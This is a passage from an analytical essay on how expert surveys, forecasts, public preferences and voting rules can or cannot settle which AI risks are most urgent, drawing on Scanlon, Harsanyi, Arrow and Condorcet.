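Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates can be fragile. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant something tiny, because a person who thinks the chance is one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. But it concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers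 to extinction and how much to survivors who have lost all power.

The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the first question, which the audience at a Harvard event answered before it began. These people had chosen to attend, and they answered a slightly different question more than two years after Grace's respondents.

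Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73% said the same of AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. The answers don't show whether respondents thought a scenario deserves concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

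Fifty-four percent of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on alignment "today" than on other problems in AI. Many apparently thought a problem could be very important without taking priority now.

### A 5% chance and a 3.4% share

O'Donovan and colleagues found that 3.4% of the AI researchers who wrote about their greatest worry mentioned existential risk. This is a share of people, while the 5% is a probability, so neither figure refutes the other, although either side of the dispute can cite one as if it did.

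We can't infer the median estimate of extinction risk from the share of researchers who worry most about extinction, or the share from the median. If 100 researchers all think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, but all worry most about its malicious use, the median estimate is 5% and the share is zero. If three of them worry most about extinction and the other 97 think it impossible, the median estimate is zero and the share is 3%.

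### Whose forecasts have been right

Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, have usually thought extinction from AI much less likely than AI experts have. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Saeri and colleagues mention this pattern as a reason to treat their own panel's numbers with caution.

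The superforecasters' record on AI is worse than their general record, which makes their general record a weaker reason to prefer the lower figure. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies were at $100 billion by July.

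Forecasts about mathematics were wrong by decades. In 2023, the researchers in Grace's survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In the next survey, in December 2024, the median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters, but had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

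Someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about its dangers, so these errors don't show that the researchers' 5% is too low. But experts do link faster progress to greater danger. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks by 2030. People who have been underestimating progress therefore have some reason to raise their estimates of the risk.

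The same survey gives less support to the Delphi panel's highest numbers. Its experts and superforecasters put the chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031, from any AI cause, at no more than one in four. The Delphi panel gave a similar chance, 21.5%, to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths. The Delphi study's use of means and its inclusion of gradual losses and damage to democracy may explain part of the gap. Even so, an official who needed a probability for a budget would get very different answers from two groups of experts questioned within a year of each other.

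Nobody can check forecasts of extinction against a record of past extinctions. The nearest test is how well forecasters have predicted both AI's abilities and its effects on the world, and their record is mixed. Capabilities advanced faster than they forecast, but most of them expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. A forecaster who greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may therefore have been less wrong about harm.

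## Whether preferences can settle what is urgent

One way to avoid leaving the value judgements in a ranking of AI risks to experts is to ask everyone which risk they want dealt with first. The case for doing so is a short argument:

1. Surveys reveal which risk people prefer to have dealt with first.
2. The risk that people prefer to have dealt with first is the most urgent.
3. Therefore surveys reveal which risk is most urgent.

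Most existing surveys don't support the first premise, because they asked about worry, probability or importance. Pollsters could fix that by asking which risk the government should act on first. If every adult in a country read a fair summary of risks A, B and C from the worked example and ranked them this way, the argument would then depend on its second premise.

That premise could mean either of two things. On the preference-based account, preferences determine which AI risk is most urgent, as votes determine who becomes mayor. Voters can't be mistaken about who has won, because winning the most votes makes a candidate mayor. The premise could instead mean that preferences are only evidence of which risk is most urgent, as a jury's verdict is only evidence of who committed a crime. A jury can convict the wrong person. Someone who rejects the preference-based account can still treat a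 survey as this kind of evidence, which may be good or bad.

### If everyone chose risk C

Suppose the whole country votes to put C first. The government therefore deals with C, then B, then the fraud, and prevents 500, 100 and 400 units of harm respectively, or 1,000 in all. Dealing with B first, then the fraud, then C would have prevented 1,450. The vote had no effect on B's closing window, so delaying B for a year still led to 400 units of harm that could have been prevented.

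A preference theorist can object that the units of harm were never neutral, and that people may have chosen C because they would find it ten times as bad as the table assumed. The measure against C would then prevent 5,000 units whether it started now or next year, so delay would still do no harm. Strong feelings about a harm can make it more important to prevent without making it more urgent to start this year. Delay does do harm if waiting is itself unpleasant, as it would be if people spent the year dreading C.

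Preferences therefore can't settle how long a measure will keep working, but they might settle how bad each harm is, which is also an input to the calculation.

### The man who would rather have a monument than a meal

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, distinguished two kinds of standard for comparing different people's gains and losses. A *subjective* standard relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and any other standard is *objective*. Scanlon observed that nearly every moral theory needs some such standard, because arguments about fair shares and rights depend on these comparisons. By urgency he meant the strength of a person's claim to help, not the harm done by delay.

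Scanlon imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man wants the monument more than the food, so on a subjective standard strangers have at least as much reason to help him build as to help him eat. Scanlon thought this was wrong, even if both kinds of help would require the same sacrifice from the strangers. The man may have some claim to help with his monument, but it is weaker than a claim to enough food.

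An AI company could face a similar pair of requests. One customer would skip meals to keep talking to a chatbot the company plans to retire. Another person can't afford meals because the company's software wrongly stopped her benefits. The customer may feel more strongly, but most people would want the engineers to fix the benefits software first.

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi describes a man who risks his life to escape a despotic government that has kept him out of university. Harsanyi takes the risk as good evidence that education matters enormously to the man, and would give his education high social priority for that reason. Suppose another man takes the same risk to build a monument to his dead wife. (The monument is to a wife rather than a god so that nobody can object that he is relying on a false belief.) If only strength of preference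 counted, the two men would have equal claims to strangers' help. Anyone who thinks the student's claim is stronger must be judging by what each man wants, since both took the same risk to get it.

Scanlon's example has little force against a committed preference theorist, who can deny that the student's claim is stronger. It would have more if he could explain why the content of a want matters. He considered and rejected the explanation that people can control their wants and so should bear the cost of expensive ones. He thought the man's claim would be equally strong whether his passion for monuments came from a deliberate decision or a series of chance encounters. In his view, the claim is weaker because a person might never have developed such a passion, whereas everyone needs food.

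Religious freedom is an awkward case for this explanation. Many people have no religion, yet a believer's claim to worship without interference seems very strong. Scanlon suggested that religion "or something like it" has a central place in anyone's life. But he needs to explain what makes other things sufficiently like religion. If it is only that people care deeply about them, then urgency again depends on strength of preference.

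Scanlon also suspected that the case for objective standards was circular. Suppose someone says that food outranks a monument because it is a more urgent interest. If food is more urgent only because people have a stronger duty to help each other get it, the argument is circular, since urgency was supposed to explain the duty.

*Well-Being and Objectivity* (Wisniewski, 2011) examines two possible foundations for urgency and finds problems with both. One is biological. People must be alive and reasonably healthy to pursue any aim, so life and health come first. This foundation suits risks that kill, but it requires a definition of health. If health means functioning normally for one's group, a heavy drinker's liver is healthy compared with other heavy drinkers' livers, and choosing a better comparison group requires a value judgement.

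The other foundation is social agreement. No society agrees unanimously, and Wisniewski doubts that a dissenter has any reason to accept a ranking just because most people do, except perhaps to avoid punishment. To give the dissenter a better reason, the majority would have to defend the values behind its ranking. Likewise, if 60% of people in a survey put fraud first, the other 40% can reasonably ask why they should accept that ranking.

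Scanlon's 1996 lecture *The Status of Well-Being* gives what seems the right reply to the worry about circularity. A justification is circular if it presupposes the principle it is meant to support, but it's unrealistic to demand that it contain no moral ideas. Someone can therefore rank AI risks on the premise that a death is worse than the loss of some savings. They have to defend that premise, though, and the monument example gives them little help with harder comparisons, such as between a rigged election and a million lost jobs.

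### Wants and judgements

Unlike Scanlon's monument builder, a survey respondent who puts extinction first usually isn't asking strangers to help with a personal project. She may be reporting a judgement about what society should do, and Scanlon's example gives no reason to discount that judgement.

People often prefer things that don't improve their own lives. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether the reader would rather have 10,000 acres of rain forest preserved or get an important boost to their career. Someone can choose the forest without believing it will make their own life better. Harsanyi separates *personal* preferences, which usually give extra weight to oneself, family and friends, from *moral* preferences, which give everyone's interests the same weight. He thinks people may form moral preferences only in rare moments when they force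 themselves to be impartial.

The philosopher Mark Sagoff drew a related contrast in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), a critique of economists' methods for making environmental decisions. A person pursues individual goals as a *consumer* but is concerned with the good of the community as a *citizen*. For convenience, a woman might use a free photo app that trains an AI model on her face, yet tell a pollster that the government should ban such apps. On Sagoff's view, counting her downloads would measure what she wants as a consumer but not what she believes as a citizen.

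Russell Keat's *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994) accepts many of Sagoff's arguments but attributes the tension to a conflict between values that people in a culture share. On that reading, the woman and her neighbours value both convenience and privacy, and the two conflict whichever role she is in, so her answer to the pollster wouldn't automatically deserve more weight than her downloads.

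According to Resources' *Environmental Economics an Epitaph*, Sagoff doubts that satisfying preferences contributes meaningfully to social welfare. In Resources' *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving*, the economist Kopp replies that people's preferences can include ethical ones about the state of society. On that view, an economist could count both the woman's wish for a ban and her wish for the app.

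Kopp is right that economists can record a moral judgement as a preference, but a judgement can be mistaken in a way that a taste, such as liking strawberry ice cream, can't. Suppose a respondent puts the fraud first because she thinks the measure against B will work just as well next year. If she learned that it would lose four-fifths of its effect by then, she would probably change her answer and admit that she had been wrong.

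If the answers are judgements, a survey collects testimony about urgency, and its value depends on how reliable the respondents are. They are likely to be more reliable on some parts of the question than on others. Someone who has lost their savings to a voice-cloning scam knows a good deal about how bad fraud is, but probably nothing about when it will be too late to control the design of pathogens. The public has also been poor at judging timing, judging by its forecasts of recent AI progress. A larger sample doesn't always help, because if a million respondents all rely on the same alarming post, their answers add little evidence beyond the post itself.

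Reading a survey as testimony saves part of the original argument, because a reliable survey would show which risk is most urgent. But respondents can be reliable only if there is a fact about which risk is most urgent for them to get right. Anyone who defends surveys in this way has therefore given up the view that preferences make a risk urgent.

Mixing judgements with wants can also be unfair. Suppose a biased program refuses loans to a nurse and her neighbour. Asked which AI risk is most urgent, the neighbour chooses biased lending, while the nurse chooses pandemics because she is thinking of strangers. If officials read each answer as the person's own stake in AI policy, they will count the harm to the neighbour from being refused a loan but ignore the same harm to the nurse. Sobel warns that theories that treat every preference as part of a person's well-being penalise altruists in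 this way.

Under Sobel's *autonomy principle*, each person decides which of her concerns get the weight she is due, as long as she is informed and understands how her weight combines with everyone else's. The nurse could then knowingly use hers to help strangers. This is probably the fairest version of a preference-based account, but few pollsters tell respondents how their answers will be used.

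### Informed preferences

People sometimes want what is bad for them. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) gives the example of someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many preference theorists would therefore correct his preference before counting it. According to the *informed desire* theory, what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the facts that aren't value judgements.

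Harsanyi similarly distinguishes *manifest* preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from *true* ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind that favours rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt also held that preferences are a guide to a person's good only if they are well informed. On this approach, the most urgent AI risk would be the one that informed people would want dealt with first.

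Judging what is good for people by their own preferences is attractive because it seems to keep out everyone else's values. Harsanyi insists that in deciding what is good for someone, the "ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". His opponents use objective lists of goods such as health, knowledge and friendship, and he would ask whose values determined the list. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, thinks that a public standard of welfare should, as far as is reasonable, include what each person wants for herself, weighted by how much it matters to her.

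This complaint applies to the severity scale in the Delphi study, since Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the public how deaths should compare with lost money. A scale based on people's own trade-offs between money and risk would have been less arbitrary. But preferences are a worse standard when people have adapted to a harm, know nothing about it, or respond the same way whatever its size.

### People who have got used to a harm

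*Adaptive preferences* are preferences that people have adjusted to fit what they can get. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen cited such adjustment as a reason not to measure how well off people are by how satisfied they feel. Someone who has learned to put up with hardship may complain little and still have a strong claim to help.

Imagine a warehouse worker whose employer's AI system has tracked her every movement for ten years. She once hated it but now ranks loss of privacy last among AI's harms. More information won't change her answer, because she knows exactly what the system records. Harsanyi could say that her state of mind doesn't favour rational choice, but he would have to decide that she is resigned rather than content, and that seems to depend on how much surveillance a person ought to accept.

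He could ask instead what she would want if she had never worked there. But a person who grew up with plenty of privacy has adapted to that too, and may be upset by trivial intrusions, so neither history is obviously the right one to use.

The worry about imposing values is partly justified here. The worker may say that she doesn't mind the tracking and would rather have higher wages, and officials should be slow to tell her that she is wrong. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, pointed out that giving him caviar would be no favour if he would like it only after educating his palate. A right to privacy that the worker would value only after years of retraining her preferences might not benefit her much now.

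If her answer is only evidence, an official can take it seriously without treating it as final. If she had never minded being tracked, her answer would be strong evidence that tracking does little harm. But people also stop complaining about harms they can't escape, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

### A risk that few people have heard of

Information helps most when people simply don't know the facts. Someone who has never heard that AI could help design a pathogen may rank fraud first, then change their mind after learning about the danger. We can call the new preference better informed without taking a view on how bad deaths are compared with lost savings.

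Nobody has all the relevant facts about a new risk. Superforecasters and AI experts disagree about the chance of extinction from AI, so a pollster would have to choose whose estimate to give respondents. A fully informed person would already know whether the catastrophe was going to happen, and would rank it last if it wasn't. Officials can't copy her ranking because they don't know the future. They need to know what people would want given the best evidence available now, and someone has to judge what that evidence is.

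An ordinary survey can't measure the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Researchers could brief participants first, but the short passages in Field's experiment didn't clearly change opinions.

Harsanyi thought that the most important source of moral and political disagreement among people of goodwill was their different expectations about the future, and he was optimistic that better information could help. Some of the dispute over AI fits this view. Researchers who think AGI is inevitable worry about different things from those who don't, and better forecasts might bring them together. But agreement on every forecast would not answer the argument that benefits elsewhere can't outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

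Heathwood suggests a way to handle ignorance without correcting anyone's preferences. Someone who eats a pie without knowing they are allergic to it satisfies one desire, but the allergic reaction then frustrates many others, such as the desire to go hiking. Similarly, a pandemic would frustrate almost all of its victims' desires, whether or not they had ever heard of AI. A preference theorist can therefore rank a pandemic as the most urgent risk even if every survey respondent ranked it last.

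This reply defends preferences well, but it doesn't support the inference from surveys. It ranks risks by how many preferences each would frustrate, how strong those preferences are and how likely the event is. A respondent's opinion about which risk should come first counts only as one more preference among thousands. So even someone who believes that well-being is entirely a matter of getting what one wants has a reason to reject the second premise.

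### Two thousand deaths or two hundred thousand

People's answers often barely change with the size of a harm. In an American study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

If people's concern about human deaths doesn't rise with the number killed, a survey could rank an AI disaster that kills 2,000 people level with one that kills 200,000. Missing facts can't explain this, since the question gives the number. An informed-desire theorist could say that respondents don't vividly appreciate what 200,000 deaths means, though perhaps nobody can. If appreciating it properly means caring a hundred times as much as about 2,000 deaths, the theorist has assumed that each death counts equally and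 that deaths add up. This is a moral assumption, and some accounts based on individual claims reject it.

Harsanyi's better answer is to have people form a moral preference between two societies by imagining an equal chance of being anyone in each. In a country of a million people, that would mean a 0.2% chance of dying in the smaller disaster and a 20% chance in the larger one. Few people would be indifferent between those odds, so their moral preferences would depend on the number of deaths.

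But Harsanyi includes the equal chance to make moral preferences impartial, and impartiality is already a moral standard. The thought experiment doesn't produce a unique ranking either. Rawls used a very similar one and reached a different conclusion, because he judged societies by the position of their worst-off members. Applying his rule crudely would rank the two disasters equally, since the worst-off people die in both. Rawls meant the rule for a society's basic institutions, however, and Harsanyi thought it highly irrational. Asking people what they would prefer behind such a veil can't settle which rule they should use there.

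Survey answers that don't vary with the number of deaths are still evidence of what people care about. The bird study suggests that people care about drowning birds, and a similar survey might show that they care about deaths from AI. But it would be a mistake to use the bird study's dollar amounts, or a ranking with the same fault, to decide how much more to spend on the larger disaster.

### What the corrections assume

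Only some corrections to people's preferences require a moral judgment. Replacing a false belief about a pathogen requires standards of evidence, but no view about which harms are worst. Correcting the warehouse worker's resignation to her situation requires a view about what she is entitled to, and making people more sensitive to the number of deaths requires a view about how much worse it is when more people die.

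Harsanyi also excludes some preferences that pass his own test. A person might know every fact, reason perfectly and still want others to suffer. Harsanyi leaves out sadism, envy, resentment and malice because he thinks goodwill towards other people is the basis of morality. If 10% of respondents wanted officials to ignore a biased lending system because it hurt a group they disliked, he would not count their answers. Most people would agree with him, but excluding those answers still depends on a moral rule about which preferences deserve weight.

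Some theorists try to avoid this by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want for her actual self. Heathwood notes that this ideal adviser might despise the actual person's ignorance and wish her ill. Requiring the adviser to want what is good for the person solves that problem but makes the theory circular, because the theory was supposed to explain what is good for her.

Scanlon raises a deeper difficulty. Suppose that someone would want to learn French if she fully appreciated the benefits of speaking it. Her reason to learn is the pleasure and other benefits of speaking French, and the desire is only a response to them. Likewise, if everyone who understood B's closing window would put B first, B is urgent because of that window, and the informed preference would be a sign that people had understood it.

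Preferences remain important when the harm is that a person's life goes worse by her own standards. As Heathwood says, it's hard to believe that we can benefit someone with things that will never interest her. If she would happily give an AI assistant her diary in return for a better calendar, officials shouldn't count this as a grave loss of privacy for her. Surveys of such trade-offs could help measure how bad present harms are, but they can't show how long a countermeasure will keep working.

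### Who gets to decide

A defender of surveys can instead argue that officials should follow the public's ranking even when it is mistaken. Scanlon finds this idea behind some formal theories of social choice, which study how a group's decisions should depend on its members' preferences. On this view, the decisions belong to the society, so its members' preferences should settle them, and second-guessing those preferences would be paternalistic.

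This is a respectable reason for a minister to start with fraud if voters want that. But it concerns the minister's authority, not how much is lost by waiting. A country can have the right to postpone the measure against B and lose 400 units, just as a patient can have the right to postpone an operation she urgently needs.

Even if we treat people's preferences as the final authority, we need limits on them that can't be derived from the preferences themselves. Scanlon notes that someone has to decide which matters are open to collective choice and whether to count preferences based on hatred of other groups. In an AI survey, that includes deciding whether a majority may vote to leave a minority exposed to a system that wrongly denies them benefits.

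## Combining many people's rankings, and who is left out

Even if a country agrees that its people's preferences should decide the order of AI risks, and agrees which preferences to exclude, people will still rank the risks differently. Officials therefore need a rule to combine their rankings. Different rules can produce different orders from the same answers.

### A vote that goes round in a circle

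Imagine a town with equal numbers of pensioners, office workers and scientists. Everyone in a group ranks three AI risks in the same way.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pensioners** | Fraud | Job loss | Catastrophe |
| **Office workers** | Job loss | Catastrophe | Fraud |
| **Scientists** | Catastrophe | Fraud | Job loss |

The pensioners and the scientists rank fraud above job loss, so fraud beats job loss by two to one. Job loss beats catastrophe by the same margin, because the pensioners and the office workers rank it higher. But the office workers and the scientists rank catastrophe above fraud, so catastrophe beats fraud by two to one. Whichever risk the council deals with first, there is another risk that two-thirds of the town rank above it.

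The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in 1785. Each person in the town has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. This gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the mayor holds a vote between fraud and job loss and then puts the winner against catastrophe, catastrophe wins. A mayor who wants the town to address fraud first can save it for the final vote, where it will win.

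The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes a pattern of preferences that prevents such cycles when the number of voters is odd. Suppose the townspeople place the risks on a line by date, from fraud through job loss to catastrophe, and each person ranks a risk lower the further it lies from their top priority. The scientists would then put job loss second and fraud last, and job loss would beat both of the others. There is some evidence that discussion can move people's rankings towards this pattern. But if the townspeople agree to think about risks in terms of their dates, their vote could avoid cycles and still neglect a distant catastrophe that can be prevented only by acting soon.

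### What a survey analyst gives up

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, never a cycle.
- If everyone puts one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
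- No one person's preferences always prevail.
- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Survey analysts usually report averages or percentages, which always produce an order, so they don't run into cycles. But analysts give up other conditions to get that order.

Ordering risks by mean rank violates the last condition. Suppose 60 people rank the risks fraud, catastrophe, job loss, and 40 rank them catastrophe, job loss, fraud. Catastrophe comes first with a mean rank of 1.6, ahead of fraud at 1.8. The 40 then hear about a wave of scams and move fraud above job loss. Fraud moves into first place with a mean rank of 1.4, although nobody has changed their mind about whether fraud or catastrophe is more urgent.

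Averaging ranks also gives people a reason to misreport their views. The 40 can improve catastrophe's place in the combined ranking by putting fraud last, whatever they think of fraud. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent points system in the 18th century, reportedly replied to this objection that his scheme was meant for honest people.

The Delphi study reported how many experts chose each risk as one of up to three main concerns. Top-three shares violate the last condition too, because a risk can drop out of someone's top three when other risks overtake it. They can even fail to reflect a unanimous preference, since if every expert ranked power centralization first and disinformation second, both would score 100%.

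Arrow's theorem covers rankings, so it doesn't directly apply to ratings such as the Delphi study's five levels of severity. Each risk's mean rating depends only on the ratings of that risk, so changing the ratings of job loss can't change the order of fraud and catastrophe. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that letting voters grade options changes the problem.

However, ratings need a shared scale. If people have very different thresholds for giving a 4, their ratings contain no more information than their rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies again. Saeri and colleagues reduced this problem by describing each level in deaths, money and other losses. A poll that asks how worried people are has no such descriptions, so one person's "very worried" may be another's "somewhat worried". A mean also treats the steps between levels as equal. A median doesn't, but it still requires people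 to use the levels in the same way.

An analyst can knowingly drop one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem if it matters little for the purpose, so political theorists who have concluded from the theorem that the will of the people is an illusion go too far. It is still sensible to calculate the result under several rules. If fraud comes first under all of them, its position doesn't depend on which of those rules the analyst chose.

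### Majorities as evidence

If survey answers are testimony about urgency, and not preferences to be added up, a mathematical argument, also from Condorcet, supports trusting majorities. Suppose 101 people vote on which of two measures is more urgent, one answer is correct, and each person independently has a 55% chance of choosing it. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, because many individual mistakes cancel out. With 1,001 people, the figure is about 99.9%.

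The same arithmetic can make a majority less reliable than one person. If each person has a 45% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 101 will be right about 16% of the time, and a larger group will do even worse.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the assumptions of independence and competence are hard to justify at the same time. People who have seen the same evidence tend to be right or wrong together. An analyst can treat their votes as independent by taking the shared evidence as given. But if that evidence is misleading, each person is probably more likely to be wrong than right.

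Their solution is to assume only that voters face favourable questions more often than equally unfavourable ones. Larger groups then still do at least as well as smaller ones, but they can still be wrong. Suppose everyone sees the same evidence about AI risk. On 60% of questions the evidence is sound, and each person has a 65% chance of being right. On the rest it is misleading, and the chance is 35%. One person will be right 53% of the time. A majority vote among 101 people will be right about 60% of the time, and a vote among a million will do no better, because about 65% of the voters will choose the wrong answer whenever the evidence is misleading.

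Neither of Condorcet's assumptions seems reliable for a new AI risk. Superforecasters, the public and most AI experts all underestimated recent progress, so their errors didn't cancel out. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that people who discover they are wrong more often than right can do better by reversing their judgements. But people need feedback to discover this. Victims and banks learn about new kinds of fraud every month, while nobody gets such feedback about extinction, so a majority is better evidence about fraud than about losing control of superintelligence.

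The wording of the options matters too. The philosopher David Estlund observed that voters may fail to recognise a very specific option as correct because anything so specific seems unlikely. A survey that offers "a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus" against "all other misuse of AI" could have this problem.

Critics also object that political questions often have no correct answer for a majority to find. There may be no correct answer to how many lost jobs are as bad as one death, but there is one to how much less effective a measure will be if it starts next year.

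### The people nobody asked

A survey's result depends on who answers, whether it asks people what they want or what they believe. In the imaginary town, all three risks have a mean rank of 2 when everyone answers. If the scientists don't answer, job loss comes first with a mean rank of 1.5 and catastrophe comes last with 2.5.

Real surveys often have a much larger gap. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers, and 3,718 wrote about their main worry. About 126 of those named existential risk. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.1%, if nobody else would have named it, to 96%, if everybody else would have. Both extremes are implausible, but to narrow the range an analyst has to assume something about the people who didn't answer.

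Pollsters often give extra weight to answers from groups that are less likely to respond. This works if the people who answered resemble the others in their group, but it can't help when nobody from a group answered.

Surveys usually leave out children. Pew and AP-NORC polled only adults, although it was high-school students who did worse in exams after losing their AI tutor. Parents can speak for their children to some extent, but they may give more weight to their own jobs than to rules for schools.

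People in poorer countries are poorly represented in most of these surveys. More than half of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues worked in the United States or the European Union, and Anthropic interviewed people in 159 countries, but only those with accounts. Even a perfect poll of Americans would leave out about 96% of the world's population, and a pathogen designed with AI could reach them just as easily.

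Future people can't answer surveys, so a survey reflects their interests only as far as living respondents care about them, however much weight those interests deserve. If AI helped a dictatorship last for centuries, for example, most of its victims wouldn't have been born when officials had the chance to prevent it.

### The case for letting people decide

A vote can be the right way to choose a policy even if it is weak evidence about urgency. If a panel of experts ranks AI risks, everyone else has to live under rules based on a judgement they had no part in. A vote gives them an equal say and gives the losers a reason to accept the result.

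This argument is stronger when the risk is imposed on people. Even if a firm is right that an accident is unlikely, that alone doesn't justify storing explosives beside a village. The villagers are entitled to a say because they might die. By their own leaders' estimates, AI companies are exposing everyone to a serious risk, and most people never agreed to it. Requiring unanimous consent would give every person a veto, so a collective decision may be the nearest practical substitute.

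The public also has reason to distrust experts with interests of their own. Company researchers may profit from the systems they assess. Researchers outside companies may depend on funders who already care most about catastrophe or about discrimination. Even honest researchers in either group can overestimate the importance of their own subject.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang (2026) reply that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company or government when they are engaged by the companies they judge and apply those companies' own thresholds. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

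Besides, the Delphi study's severity scale equated deaths with dollars, and experts on AI have no special skill at making that comparison.

These are good reasons to give the public authority over AI policy, but they don't make the public right about urgency. People who lose a vote can obey the result and still argue that the majority was wrong. Their argument would make no sense if the majority's choice determined which risk was most urgent. Likewise, a biologist who correctly warns that time to act is running out has no authority to overrule parliament.

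The argument from consent also limits what a national majority may decide. Voters can consent to a risk to themselves, but if they postpone a measure against a pandemic, they also put at risk foreigners and children who had no vote.

### A public ranking for OpenAI

Kevin Frazier notes in his introduction to an interview with Tang that polls show only broadly what people want from AI regulation (*Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, 2026). Several organisations have tried to find out more by letting people propose or discuss options.

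The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an early attempt to combine many people's priorities. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 American adults took a wiki survey, in which they chose between pairs of statements about what they wanted to ensure in making AI safe and could add statements of their own. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results. Of the 136 statements on the final list, the Project's staff wrote 92 and participants wrote 44, including all of the top five.

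Each statement received a score based on its wins and losses. The top statement, with a score of 67, was that people should understand AI fully and be wary of relying on something they don't understand. A call for sufficient regulation scored 66. A call to get rid of regulation and let AI "run wild" came last, with 20.

The Project also sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance ranked above every type of harm. Among the harms, misuse came first and advanced AI third, ahead of bias and of social and economic effects such as job losses. In the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, by contrast, messages about jobs did far better than messages about extinction, but those tests measured what would make people act.

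But the exercise favored uncontroversial statements. The wish that AI should help people and not hurt them came fourth, while a statement that AI should be regulated like nuclear weapons scored only 35. The winning statement combined two wishes. The Project concluded that people were worried about overreliance, but its category for effects on people's thinking came only 12th. Perhaps many people voted for the winning statement because of the part about understanding AI.

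The moderators also removed statements that they could not act on, including one that humankind shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all. Anyone who held that view could only choose among ways of continuing with AI. A cycle would not show up in scores based on wins and losses, because fraud, job loss and catastrophe in the imaginary town all have the same number of each.

Six participants later joined a discussion with OpenAI. One said that ChatGPT might weaken independent thinking the way satellite navigation had weakened people's memory for places. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended tests for overreliance, monitoring of AI after release, and permanent ways for the public to contribute. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work it was already doing. In its published response, OpenAI did not set a deadline for new tests or name a decision that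 the ranking had changed.

Later exercises gave people more chance to deliberate, but on narrower questions. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared their views with those of control groups, which helps separate the effect of deliberation from changes in public opinion. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents with companies including Microsoft and PayPal. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the forum's guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither subject required participants to weigh present harms against catastrophes.

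### Experts, the public and pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency faced a similar conflict over priorities in the 1980s. Its report *Unfinished Business* (1987) examined whether the agency was spending too much on low-level exposure to toxic substances and too little on other risks, including climate change. The agency's experts compared 31 environmental problems and found that its programmes matched public opinion more closely than they matched the estimated risks.

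Polls in 1987 showed that the public worried a lot about chemical waste and accidents at chemical plants, and little about indoor air pollution and global warming. Flynn lists indoor air pollution, radon in homes and damage to the ozone layer among the problems with relatively high risk but little EPA effort. The public's low concern about global warming now looks like a poor guide to the harm that delay would do.

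The experts did not conclude that the EPA should abandon the problems they ranked low, some of which may have been low because the agency was already working on them. The same could happen with AI. If good safeguards keep chatbots from helping with fraud, fraud will rank low in a survey of remaining harm, and officials who then cut the safeguards will bring it back.

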